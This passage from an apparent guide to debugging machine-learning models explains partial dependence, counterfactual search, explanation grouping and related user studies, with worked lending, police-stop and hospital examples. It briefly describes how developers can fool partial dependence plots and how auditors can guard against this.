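Checking every pair of features by hand is slow. With 20 features and ten values each, one case needs 200 predictions for its individual curves and 19,000 for all 190 pairs, and then someone has to look at 190 charts. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that changes several features at once, by moving a case along a chosen direction, and picks out interesting plots automatically. However, a mixture of six features is harder to explain to a colleague than "the score falls when income falls", which is a hypothesis anyone can test.

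### Impossible cases

Changing the baker's employment type from "self-employed" to "salaried" raised her score from 0.41 to 0.63. But if the lender's data also includes her employer's name and her business's profits, the edited record describes a salaried woman with no employer and a bakery's profits. The training data contains no one like that, so some of the rise may be due to the contradictory record rather than to employment type.

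Partial dependence creates many such records, because it gives every case every value of the feature. In Britton's example, the calculation makes children in a set of health records as tall as the tallest adult, perhaps six feet. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives a subtler example from a heart disease dataset, where older patients tend to reach a lower maximum heart rate during exercise. The curve for age changes each patient's age but keeps their maximum heart rate, so it includes 80-year-olds with the maximum heart rates of 20-year-olds.

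Each value in an impossible case can be ordinary by itself. For example, suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.85, and a case is one standard deviation below average on the second. About one case in six is at least that low. A user then sets the first feature to two standard deviations above average, which about one case in 44 exceeds. Among real cases with that value of the second feature, only about one in 30 million would have a first feature that high. Prospector greys out impossible values, but that wouldn't prevent this edit, because neither value is impossible.

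On such inputs, the model has to extrapolate, and its output depends more on its mathematical form than on the data. A linear model extends its line, while a neural network may output almost anything. Because of this extrapolation, the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch have argued, methods that replace a feature's values without regard to the other features are misleading when features are correlated. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests that models built from decision trees suffer less, because a tree can only output values that it learned from real cases, but the paper did not test this explanation directly.

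The same paper offers a way to detect the problem, which is to treat a model's partial dependence curves as a simple predictor and check whether reweighting the curves improves it. If the features are independent, reweighting can't help. In simulations, the gain was roughly 1–2% at a correlation of 0.30, 4–18% at 0.60 and 4–59% at 0.85. A gain is therefore a warning that the features depend on one another. Because the ranges are wide, the size of the gain is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is, and it isn't comparable between models.

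The best-known alternative to partial dependence is accumulated local effects. Slides that IISE, an institute of industrial and systems engineers, has published on this method note that large observational datasets almost always have correlated features. The method works in small steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals, such as heights of 120 to 130 cm.
2. For each case that really falls in an interval, compute the score at its upper end minus the score at its lower end.
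3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

No child ever gets an adult's height, because each case moves only within its own interval. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the exact form:

ALE(*v*) = ∫ E[∂*s*/∂*z* | *x*_f = *z*] d*z* − *C*

The integral runs from the bottom of the feature's range to *v*. The expression inside it is the average slope of the score among cases whose feature value is *z*, and *C* is a constant that sets the curve's average to zero.

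This replaces the average curve but not the individual one, so it gives no curve for Person D or the baker. Opposite effects can also cancel out in it, as in partial dependence. Yelp's "nearby" individual plots come closer to what an inspector needs. They show how each prediction responds to small changes around the case's own value, rather than across the whole range. Small changes are more likely to produce a possible case, but these plots can't show the effect of a large change.

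If the software reports a score of 0.63 for an impossible case, that is still what the model outputs for that record. A developer may want to know it, since real data also contains contradictory records. But it is a mistake to take the score as evidence of how the model treats real salaried people. The practitioner can guard against this by editing related features together, or by finding real cases close to the edited one and checking that they get similar scores.

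### Plots that someone has manipulated

A dishonest developer can also exploit extrapolation to hide how a model behaves. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) demonstrates a model that gives its normal predictions for inputs that resemble real data, but gives values chosen to produce whatever curve the developer wants for the artificial combinations that partial dependence creates. The model could still discriminate against real applicants while its chart for the relevant feature looked harmless.

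Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, reach a similar result by altering the data instead. Partial dependence is an average over a dataset, so changing the dataset can bend or shift the curve. They consider this alarming in finance and medicine, where auditors may rely on such charts.

Developers debugging their own model have no reason to mount these attacks, so the attacks matter mainly to outsiders who have to trust someone else's model or data. An auditor can block the second attack by insisting on data from an independent source. The first is harder to block, but it works only if the model can distinguish artificial inputs from real ones. Comparing the model's decisions on real applicants from different groups avoids artificial inputs altogether, and small edits that leave a record plausible are much harder to detect than the inputs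 needed to plot a curve across a feature's whole range.

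## Finding the most similar case with the opposite prediction

Given one case, the software finds its nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar case in the dataset that the model classified differently. Any difference between the two cases might explain the different predictions. The practitioner doesn't have to guess which feature to change, as they would when editing a case.

### How the What-If Tool measures similarity

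When a user selects a case and turns on the search, the tool excludes every loaded case with the same predicted label. It then measures the distance from the selected case to each remaining case and displays the closest one beside it. According to the What-If Tool's *How To*, values that differ between the two cases appear in green. PAIR explains that when there are more than two classes, any other class counts as different. For a regression model, the two predictions must differ by a minimum amount, which is the standard deviation of all the predictions unless the user changes it.

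Wexler and colleagues describe how the tool calculates distance. For a numeric feature, it divides the difference between two values, *a* and *b*, by the feature's standard deviation σ across the dataset:

|*a* − *b*| / σ

For a categorical feature, equal values cost nothing. Different values cost the probability that two cases drawn at random would share a value. If *p*ᵥ is the share of cases with value *v*, this is

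Σᵥ *p*ᵥ²

The default total, called L1, is the sum of these per-feature distances. The alternative, L2, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The online documentation also describes a choice between L1 and L2, as the paper does, but leaves the details for a later tutorial. PAIR adds that, by default, the tool leaves out any feature whose value is different in every case.

This worked example uses the lender's model and invented individual records. The baker scored 0.41, and the model accepted borrowers A and B. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 years for age and $14,000 for income. Since 90% of borrowers are salaried and 10% are self-employed, a mismatch in employment adds 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 to the distance between two borrowers.

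| | Baker | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | self-employed | salaried | self-employed |
| Age | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| Income | $38,000 | $38,000 | $45,000 |
| L1 distance from baker | | 0.82 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| L2 distance from baker | | 0.82 | √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 |

With L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual is A, which suggests that the model gives self-employed people lower scores. L2 distance favours several small differences over one large one, so the nearest counterfactual becomes B, which suggests that the baker is too young or earns too little. Neither setting is wrong, so it is worth trying both before forming a hypothesis.

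### Why Person D's match had no capital gain

The neural network labelled Person D a low earner. D's nearest counterfactual, the most similar person labelled a high earner, was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero instead of $3,411. The lower gain looks odd, because raising D's gain had also changed the prediction to high income.

The dip in the network's curve for small gains explains both results, because either raising or lowering D's gain could move it out of the dip. Wexler and colleagues are inconsistent about how a gain of zero affects the network's prediction. In their text they call it a sign of high income, but in the caption to their chart they write that it doesn't necessarily indicate high or low income. The caption is more plausible, since most people in the data have no capital gain and most of those are low earners.

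A match with no capital gain was also likely whatever the network had learned about capital gains, because most of the candidates probably had none. The distance measure made it more likely by making small gains look close to zero, since the few gains near $100,000 inflate the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of $7,000, for example, the gap in capital gain between D and the match would add 0.49 to the distance, while a difference in sex would add 0.56 in this sample of 339 men and 161 women.

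The match alone therefore doesn't show that capital gain explains the different predictions. The longer hours might be enough to change the prediction. To find out, the practitioner can copy the match's values into D's record, first one at a time and then in pairs. Three differences give six mixed records to try, though some combinations may be unrealistic.

A case and its nearest counterfactual may differ in ways that aren't needed to change the prediction. In the What-If Tool's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a linear classifier gave a 42-year-old a score of 0.472, just below the threshold. The nearest counterfactual was slightly older and had a different occupation. But changing only the person's age to 48 raised the score to 0.510, so a different occupation wasn't necessary to change the prediction.

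### The Boston police stops

A group of MIT students used the search to study stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person they had stopped, using a sample drawn from more than 150,000 police records from 2011 to 2015. The inputs include the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and location, and the officer's name.

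The students looked at stops with scores close to 0.5. Wexler and colleagues report that for many of these, "ignoring encounter date and time", the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer. The students hadn't planned to pay much attention to the officers, but they concluded that the officer was the most important input, ahead of age, gender and race.

The search suggested a hypothesis that the students had not thought of, as its designers hoped. But this is weak evidence for the ranking, because a change of officer adds almost nothing to the distance. Suppose 1,000 officers each made the same number of stops. A mismatch in officer then adds 0.001, as much as an age difference of about four days if age has a standard deviation of 12 years. A mismatch in a feature with two values, such as sex in the Census data, always adds at least 0.5. The search will therefore return a stop by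 a different officer long before one of a person of a different gender, even if the model gives the officer little weight.

Some difference between the two records must have changed the prediction, because a model can't give identical records different labels. But the date and time are also inputs to the model, so either could be responsible. Wexler and colleagues don't explain whether the students disregarded them or the tool left them out, as it would a timestamp unique to each stop. The effect may also be tiny, since near the threshold a change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to reverse the label.

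For any one stop, a practitioner can test whether the officer or the date and time accounts for the different labels by editing the original record. The practitioner copies in only the match's officer and reruns the model, then restores the original officer, copies in the match's date and time, and runs it again. If only the change of officer reverses the label, the officer accounts for the difference. To rank the officer above race, the students would need to repeat these edits on randomly chosen stops and compare the average change in score with the average change from editing race. They did edit some of the stops near 0.5, but Wexler and colleagues don't report what happened when they changed only the officer.

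Even a large effect would only tell us about the students' model. Officers work in different units and on different shifts, and a model without data on those assignments may attribute their effects to the officer's name.

Users of the notebook version can supply their own distance function, for instance one that adds the same amount for every categorical mismatch. Another option is to derive the distance from the model itself. YDF, a software library for decision forests, uses a measure that the statistician Leo Breiman proposed for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. Two cases are close if many of the trees sort them into the same final group, so a feature that no tree uses has no effect on the distance. This measure only works with forests and requires access to the model's internal structure.

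### Comparing with a real case or an artificial one

The tool's designers took the term "counterfactual" from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which uses it differently, to mean an altered version of the same case. The alteration shows which values would have led to another score if all the others had stayed the same. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the alteration is as small as possible.

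Software can generate such a case by searching for the altered record *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original record, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered one, *y*′ is the desired score, and *d* is the distance between the two records. λ sets how heavily a wrong score is penalized relative to a large change, and the software raises it until the score is close enough to *y*′. Suppose the baker's score of 0.41 rises by 0.09 for each unit of distance added to her income, and the target is 0.5. With λ = 100, the best change is 0.38 units, which raises her score only to 0.44. With λ = 1,000, the best change is 0.94 units, which raises her score to 0.494.

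*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues use. It divides the difference in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value and the median. Extreme values affect the median absolute deviation much less than they affect the standard deviation. But the measure fails for capital gain in the Census data, where most values are zero, so the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero and the formula divides by zero.

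*Visual Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) describes ViCE, an interactive tool that generates cases in small steps. It divides each feature's range into ten bins and tries moving each feature one bin up or down. It keeps the move that pushes the score furthest in the desired direction, then repeats. It stops when the label changes, or when it would have to alter more than five features or move one by more than five bins. Users can lock features they don't want changed.

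A model wrongly predicted that one patient had diabetes, and ViCE found that slightly higher blood pressure and thicker skin would reverse the prediction. These changes would be absurd as medical advice, so they give a developer reason to check whether the model has learned these relationships backwards.

A step-by-step search can fail even when a solution exists. In the earlier example with annual and monthly income, nothing would direct the search to lower both. ViCE also can't handle categorical features properly, so it could not have suggested changing the employment type of the baker or the police officer.

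Retrieved cases are at least real, but they may differ from the original in too many ways to be informative. Keane and Smyth give an example from a dataset on drink-driving. A man who had six drinks in an hour on an empty stomach was over the limit. A useful comparison is an otherwise identical man who had his drinks over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A poor comparison is a woman who had slightly more to drink over three hours on a full stomach.

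The researchers called a counterfactual good if it differed from the original case in at most two features, and looked for such pairs in 20 widely used datasets. In 17 of them, the share of good pairs among all pairs from different classes rounded to zero. This test counted two incomes a dollar apart as different, but good pairs were still rare when the researchers allowed a tolerance of 1%. Even a low share can be enough, however, because a practitioner needs only one good match for each case. If 0.2% of pairs were good, a case with 1,000 candidates would have two good matches on average.

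Real cases are also better for finding flaws because their true labels may be known. If the baker and borrower A both repaid their loans but the model accepted only A, the model was wrong about the baker. An artificial borrower has no repayment outcome, so a generated case can show how the model responds but not whether that response is correct.

Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* describes a dashboard that can either retrieve the closest suitable cases from the training data or generate new ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects among them.

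### When there are several answers

A case usually has many possible counterfactuals, and when it does, no single one is "the reason" for the prediction. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a homeowner whose application for credit scored 29%. ViCE first suggested, among other changes, more accounts in good standing and a longer time since the last missed payment. When they locked the features that only time could change, it suggested a longer average credit history. When they locked that too, it found no counterfactual. They then unlocked an external credit rating, and ViCE suggested improving it by a large amount.

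Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of distance measure depends on the context, and that several varied counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. DiCE, a library for generating counterfactuals, follows this approach by looking for a set of cases that are close to the original but different from one another. It also lets users limit the values each feature may take.

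With real cases, a practitioner can look at the ten nearest cases that the model classified differently instead of just one, and it helps to compare them with the ten nearest that it classified the same way. For example, finding a different police officer in nine of the ten opposite cases is not striking if nine of the ten others also involve a different officer. The What-If Tool makes this comparison fairly easy because it can plot all the loaded cases by their distance from the selected one and colour them by prediction.

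### Changing only a person's race or sex

A user of the What-If Tool can ask whether a woman would have got a loan if she were a man by making one edit. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that such questions may not make sense.

Kasirzadeh and Smart consider the claim that a woman named Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. Judging the claim means imagining Nora with a different race and everything else unchanged. Whether that is possible depends on what race is. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which would leave nothing to change. Others hold that race is a social category that history and power relations have created, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary it like an ordinary variable. They think the change may make sense only if race is a biological trait that can be swapped by itself,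 a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a job application to illustrate the difficulty of changing only one thing. If someone changes the applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, the edit also changes the social meaning of the name and degree.

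One reply is that the edit changes a record, not a person. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the values fed into an algorithm. The inputs cause the output, however the true features affect one another, so the question "What does the model output if this field contains another value?" has a definite answer. This reply works for debugging, where the practitioner wants to know whether the model uses the field, but it doesn't support the claim that Nora herself would have got the loan.

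Other replies try to defend the larger question. Some researchers propose studying the effect of perceived race rather than race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people don't agree on what they perceive as race either. Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a higher-level description of many specific attributes, in the way that "red" covers crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, changing race means changing some of the attributes that make it up.

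For someone using an inspection tool, this means editing a group of fields together and stating which ones. In a well-known hiring experiment, researchers varied a single attribute by sending employers CVs with names that sounded either white or Black. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Whether the group should also include school, neighbourhood or occupation is partly a moral question, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't answer it. A practitioner can try several groups and report the result for each.

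Retrieving a real case avoids the need to imagine a different Nora, since the match is another applicant. But it relies on a measure of similarity, and Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that similarity is too vague to give one right answer. In the What-If Tool, the choice of formula determines how much race counts. More than 4,200 of the 5,000 people in the walkthrough's Census data are white, so a mismatch in race adds at least 0.7 to the distance between two people. The nearest counterfactual will therefore usually be someone of the same race, even if race strongly affects the model's predictions.

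### Do counterfactuals help people understand a model?

Recent user studies give little reason to think that a single counterfactual teaches people much about a model, though most of these studies are about people who receive or use predictions rather than developers looking for flaws.

People often prefer a counterfactual other than the closest one. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the closest counterfactual only 64% of the time. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), with about 200 respondents, found that satisfaction depended most on whether the change seemed feasible and whether people trusted it to work. Developers have different needs, so ViCE's suggestion of thicker skin could help a developer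 find a mistake in the model even though it would not satisfy a patient.

In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the importance of each feature. Six participants described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read, while another six criticised them, some for being unclear.

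Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested understanding more directly by asking 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, though the researchers call ranges superior.

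The participants then had to guess what the AI would predict for new houses. Developers do something similar when they use one case to form a hypothesis about others. No group that had seen explanations did significantly better than the group that hadn't.

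## Grouping cases by the features the model relied on

Editing a case or finding its nearest counterfactual explains only one prediction, so the practitioner has to guess whether the model treats other cases the same way. Software can reduce this guesswork by explaining every prediction in the dataset and grouping the cases that share an explanation. If a model flags 200 patients because of the same drug, a doctor can judge that reason once instead of 200 times and see how often it led to an error.

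### Removing features until the label changes

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed the underlying method to explain why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content. They define an explanation as a set of words on the page. Deleting all of them changes the predicted class, but deleting only some of them does not. If *C* is the classifier, *D* the page and *E* the set of words, then

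*C*(*D* without *E*) ≠ *C*(*D*), but *C*(*D* without *E*′) = *C*(*D*)

for every smaller set *E*′ taken from *E*.

A page with 50 different words has more than a quadrillion possible sets of words to delete, so the search can't try them all. It first deletes each word by itself. It then takes the deletion that moved the score furthest towards the other class, tries deleting each of the remaining words along with it, and continues in this way until the class changes. The first explanation it finds is always as short as possible if the model is linear, but a shorter one may exist for other models.

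In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) adapted the search to medical records that list the drugs each patient received. Removing a drug means changing its entry from present to absent. As an example with invented scores, suppose a model predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient, using a threshold of 0.5, and one patient received an antibiotic, saline and a painkiller.

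| Removed from the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 |
| Painkiller | 0.79 |
| Saline | 0.76 |
| Antibiotic | 0.62 |
| Antibiotic and painkiller | 0.58 |
| Antibiotic and saline | 0.44 |

The software removes the antibiotic first because that lowers the score the most. The score is still above 0.5, so the software tries removing a second drug as well. Removing the saline changes the label, so the explanation is {antibiotic, saline}.

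The search can stall when two features duplicate each other, as annual and monthly income did in the earlier lending example. Suppose another patient received two antibiotics and a painkiller, and the score stays at 0.80 unless both antibiotics are removed. No single removal changes the score, so the original search fails for this patient. *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) describes a fix that removes a feature at random and continues the search. The software might remove the painkiller, then one antibiotic and then the other, which changes the label. A clean-up step then puts back any feature whose removal made no difference, here the painkiller, leaving only the two antibiotics removed.

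The software then groups all patients with the same removed set, whatever other drugs they received. However, a case can have many valid explanations. Martens and Provost's search found an average of 35 for each page that a linear model wrongly labelled as adult content, and about 26 for each page that it labelled correctly. If a tool keeps only one explanation per case, a tiny difference in score can put two patients with nearly identical records in different groups. The size of the antibiotic group may therefore understate how many predictions depend on antibiotics.

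### Counting the words behind adult-content labels

Martens and Provost tested their method on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Their linear classifier labelled about 96% of the test pages correctly, but a list of the words with the largest weights was a poor guide to its decisions. For 100 pages that the model had labelled as adult content, they needed more than 2,000 of the top words to explain the labels of even half the pages.

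The explanations for single pages were much shorter, about 15 words on average, but together they used 810 different words, some of them Spanish. A list of the words that appeared most often in these explanations accounted for more pages than an equally long list of the words with the largest weights.

Words that recur across explanations can also suggest that several errors share a cause. Martens and Provost show explanations for three harmless pages that the model labelled as adult content. All three explanations include "searches", and two also include "welcome" and "domain". The other words include "airline", "investments" and "fund", which have no obvious connection with adult content.

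To investigate one of these pages, the researchers looked up the most similar page in the training data. It shared 44 of the first page's 57 words, had an adult label, and was probably a list of links on various topics. The label might have been a mistake, or the page might have contained adult images, which a text classifier can't detect. Either way, the developers knew which training page to check. Other explanations contained plainly sexual words, which showed that the model was right and the human label was wrong.

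### From statistics to groups to records

Explanation Explorer, a tool by Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, has three linked views. The first shows how cases are distributed across correct and incorrect predictions, and lets the user select a subset such as the false positives. The second lists groups of cases that have the same explanation. The third shows the records of individual cases, where the user can look for the cause of a pattern. The user sees a group before opening any of its cases, which reverses the usual order of case-by-case inspection.

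The tool also gives an odds ratio for groups, with a confidence interval. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in a group with the odds among everyone else. If *a* patients in the group were admitted and *b* were not, and *c* patients outside it were admitted and *d* were not, the ratio is

OR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*)

and the standard 95% confidence interval runs between

exp(ln OR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

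A ratio of 1 means the group's odds are the same as everyone else's. Here are two invented groups from a dataset of 1,000 patients, of whom 280 were admitted.

| Group | Admitted | Not admitted | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic and saline | 45 | 15 | 9.0 | 4.9 to 16.4 |
| A rare drug | 4 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.9 to 28.6 |

Patients in the first group clearly had higher odds of admission. The second group is too small to tell whether its odds were higher, because its interval includes 1. The formula fails if everyone in a group was admitted, because *b* is then zero.

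An odds ratio calculated from true outcomes describes the patients rather than the model, so it is a useful check on the model. If the model predicts admission for everyone in a group whose odds ratio is close to 1, it is relying on a drug that barely helps predict who is admitted.

### Predicting hospital admission from medications

The researchers tried the tool on a model that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, using data on 5,980 patients and the medications they had received. On test data, the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80. This means that if one admitted patient and one patient who was not admitted are chosen at random, the model gives the admitted patient the higher score about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

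Some of the groups were based on features that made little sense as reasons for admission. The team found sodium chloride (saline) and a contrast agent for CT scans ambiguous. Emergency departments give saline for both trivial and serious complaints. A contrast agent shows that a doctor ordered a scan but not what the scan found, so a patient with a clear scan may go home while one with internal bleeding stays.

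A clinician can recognize this kind of weakness from the name of the drug, but an AUC of 0.80 doesn't reveal it. In these groups, the model lacks the information that would separate the patients who stay from those who leave, so the remedy is to add features rather than correct the existing ones.

The team also worked with a much larger dataset of 154,580 patients, roughly half of whom had no recorded medication. A model that uses only medications must give all the patients with no recorded medication the same score. The removal method can't explain their predictions, because there is nothing to remove. Martens and Provost had encountered the same problem with pages that contained none of the words their model used, and suggested treating the missing explanation as a sign that the model needs more features.

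If half of the admitted patients and half of the others had no medication, a quarter of all pairs would be ties, and even a model that ranked every other pair correctly would have an AUC of only 0.875. The medication model scored 0.68 on the larger dataset, so it had problems besides the empty records. Finding the empty records didn't require explanations, since a count of the drugs per patient shows them immediately.

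### Label leakage

When the researchers added the patients' diagnoses to the model, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.88. They judged this to be label leakage, where a feature contains information about the answer that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. Hospitals often finalize diagnosis codes after a visit, so a code may reflect tests that doctors ran after deciding to admit the patient. Some codes may also be common only among people who stayed overnight.

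Testing on held-out patients doesn't catch this, because their records contain the same leak. The AUC would stay high until someone used the model on patients in the waiting room, who have no final diagnosis yet. Explanations help because they show which features led to the good predictions, and someone who knows the hospital's record-keeping can say when staff enter each one.

But some of the rise from 0.68 to 0.88 might have been legitimate, since a doctor who suspects a heart attack on arrival has good reason to expect an admission. One could test this by retraining the model using only diagnoses timestamped before the admission decision. If the AUC stayed well above 0.68, the early diagnoses would be useful, and the drop from 0.88 would show how much the model had gained from the late ones.

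### How far the hospital case can be trusted

The clinicians and data scientists who used the tool also co-wrote the paper. They knew the data well, as people debugging their own model usually do, but they also had a stake in the tool's success and could ask its designers for help. Like the diabetes study of Prospector, this case had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the team would have found the same problems just as quickly with a table of error rates for each drug.

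The odds ratios also need caution because the team scanned many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. Among 200 groups whose true odds match everyone else's, about ten will have a 95% interval that excludes 1 by chance, so an interesting group still needs testing on new cases. This matters less for the leak and the missing medications, which don't rest on odds ratios.

The method also works only with binary features, and each case should have only a few of them. Deleting a drug from a list gives a record that could easily be real, but there is no obvious way to delete someone's age or blood pressure. People must also be able to interpret each feature. Martens and Provost give the example of a model that predicts from the web addresses people have visited. If a company has scrambled the addresses for privacy, the explanation will be a list of meaningless codes.

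### Doctors' reviews in Rivelo

Tamagnini and colleagues built a similar tool, Rivelo, and used it on a random forest (AUC 0.875) that classified Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative. Each of the model's 2,965 features recorded whether a review contained a certain word. Rivelo starts from features instead of predictions. It ranks the words by how many explanations they appear in and shows the number of errors beside each one. When a user selects a word, Rivelo shows the groups that contain it, and then the reviews themselves.

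One of the most common words in explanations of positive predictions was "Dr.", a neutral word. The researchers read the reviews and found that satisfied patients tended to write "Dr." followed by a name, while unhappy ones tended to write "the doctor". The model had learned a real pattern, but it might not hold on another website. The model's few errors included reviews that used "Dr." without a name, such as one that described the doctor as nice and the staff as rude.

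The word "great" led to errors with a more familiar cause. Some reviewers were sarcastic and others wrote "not great". The model couldn't distinguish either from praise because it recorded only which words were present. The researchers suggested giving it a way to detect negation. They had to read the reviews to reach both findings, since the groups only indicated which ones to read.

The search found explanations of at most five words for 64% of the reviews. The clean-up step shortened many longer explanations and raised this share to 77%. Anyone who looks for flaws only among the groups will miss those that affect the remaining 23%, which are the reviews whose label is hardest to change by removing a few words rather than a random sample. Computing and cleaning up the explanations took about three hours, so the software has to prepare them before the user starts work. Tamagnini and colleagues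 say they had not tested Rivelo in a user study.

### Grouping cases with numerical features

To handle ordinary tables, a tool has to replace the removed set. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses attributions instead, which are numbers that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A case with 37 features has a list of 37 attributions, whether or not the features are binary. SUBPLEX compresses these lists, divides the cases into as many clusters as the user chooses, and draws them on a map where cases with similar attributions lie close together. Bar charts show each feature's average attribution in each cluster.

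A demonstration of this method used a neural network that accepted or rejected 6,600 credit applicants. A data scientist first removed a cluster of applicants for whom no feature had a large attribution. The remaining clusters differed in which features mattered most, such as recent credit enquiries in one and the age of the applicant's accounts in another.

Another of their experiments suggests that removing the first cluster was risky. They added meaningless random features to the data and retrained the network. These features had relatively high attributions only in the clusters with no clear main feature. The model may therefore be least reliable on the applicants whom a user is tempted to discard as noise.

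Clusters of attributions are also harder to interpret than removed sets. Everyone in the {antibiotic, saline} group has exactly the same explanation, but members of a SUBPLEX cluster only have similar ones, and asking for six clusters instead of five may change who is grouped together. Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists, and most were sceptical about the map. One found the locations of the points confusing and asked what the space meant. The interviews recorded opinions and did not test whether the scientists' conclusions about the model were correct.

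Britton's tool VINE clusters individual curves by their slopes. It describes each cluster by the single split, such as "temperature above 20 degrees", that best separates its cases from all the others, and it merges clusters with nearly the same rule. Of the three kinds of group, this one comes closest to a hypothesis in words. But a single split can't describe a group defined by two features together, such as self-employed people with low incomes. Britton tested VINE computationally, without users, on three datasets with numerical targets.

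The table compares what the tools group and what the user learns about each group.

| Tool | What it groups by | What describes a group | Kind of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Explorer, Rivelo | Features whose removal changes the label | The exact set of removed features | Binary |
| SUBPLEX | Attributions of all features | Average attribution of each feature | Any |
| VINE | Shape of the curve for one feature | A rule with one split | Any |

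### Newer tools

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) clusters cases by their SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. The paper tested three kinds of classifier on simulated data in which one class had two distinct subgroups. The clusters matched the subgroups for all three classifiers, so the approach can recover real groups, at least when they are cleanly separated. Groups in real data are rarely so clearly separated, and nobody knows in advance how many there are.

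*Explanation Navigator* (2026), by contrast, is a conversational tool whose functions include selecting the cases that meet a condition, computing which features matter most in that subgroup, and retrieving a few representative cases. A lender could ask about rejected self-employed applicants and see which features most affected their scores. It is easier to use than a map of clusters but, as with slices, the user has to think of the subgroup first.

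*VibE* (2025) lets users compare an image model's performance on two subgroups. It can also add a sentence stating whether the difference is statistically significant, based on whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. This rule is cautious, because the intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test of the difference would be significant.

### Does grouping help people notice a bias?

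Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) tested this directly in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, which they describe as work in progress. They showed 100 people two models that classified houses as high-priced or low-priced. One was 88% accurate but reflected a bias in its data that made larger houses look cheaper. The other was 82% accurate and made more sense. Participants saw either a table of single houses or histograms that combined many houses, with or without explanations of the predictions. They then said which model they preferred and why.

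Among people who saw explanations, those with histograms detected the bias significantly more often than those with the table, which supports the idea behind grouping. But people who saw the table without explanations did about as well as those with histograms. Explanations of single houses seem to have distracted people from a pattern visible in the data, and combining the explanations only made up for this. The researchers deliberately chose a bias that people could find in every condition, and they expect histograms to have a larger advantage with bigger datasets or more complicated errors.

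A quarter of the participants who noticed the bias still trusted the biased model, and some explained that it was the more accurate of the two.

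## Comparing two models case by case

Some participants preferred the biased house-price model because of its accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show which houses a model gets wrong. Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on different cases. A practitioner can run both on the same data and read the short list of cases where they differ.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose the lender trains a second model, which also classifies 950 of the 1,000 borrowers correctly. Comparing the two models borrower by borrower might give this table.

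| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 920 | 30 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 20 |

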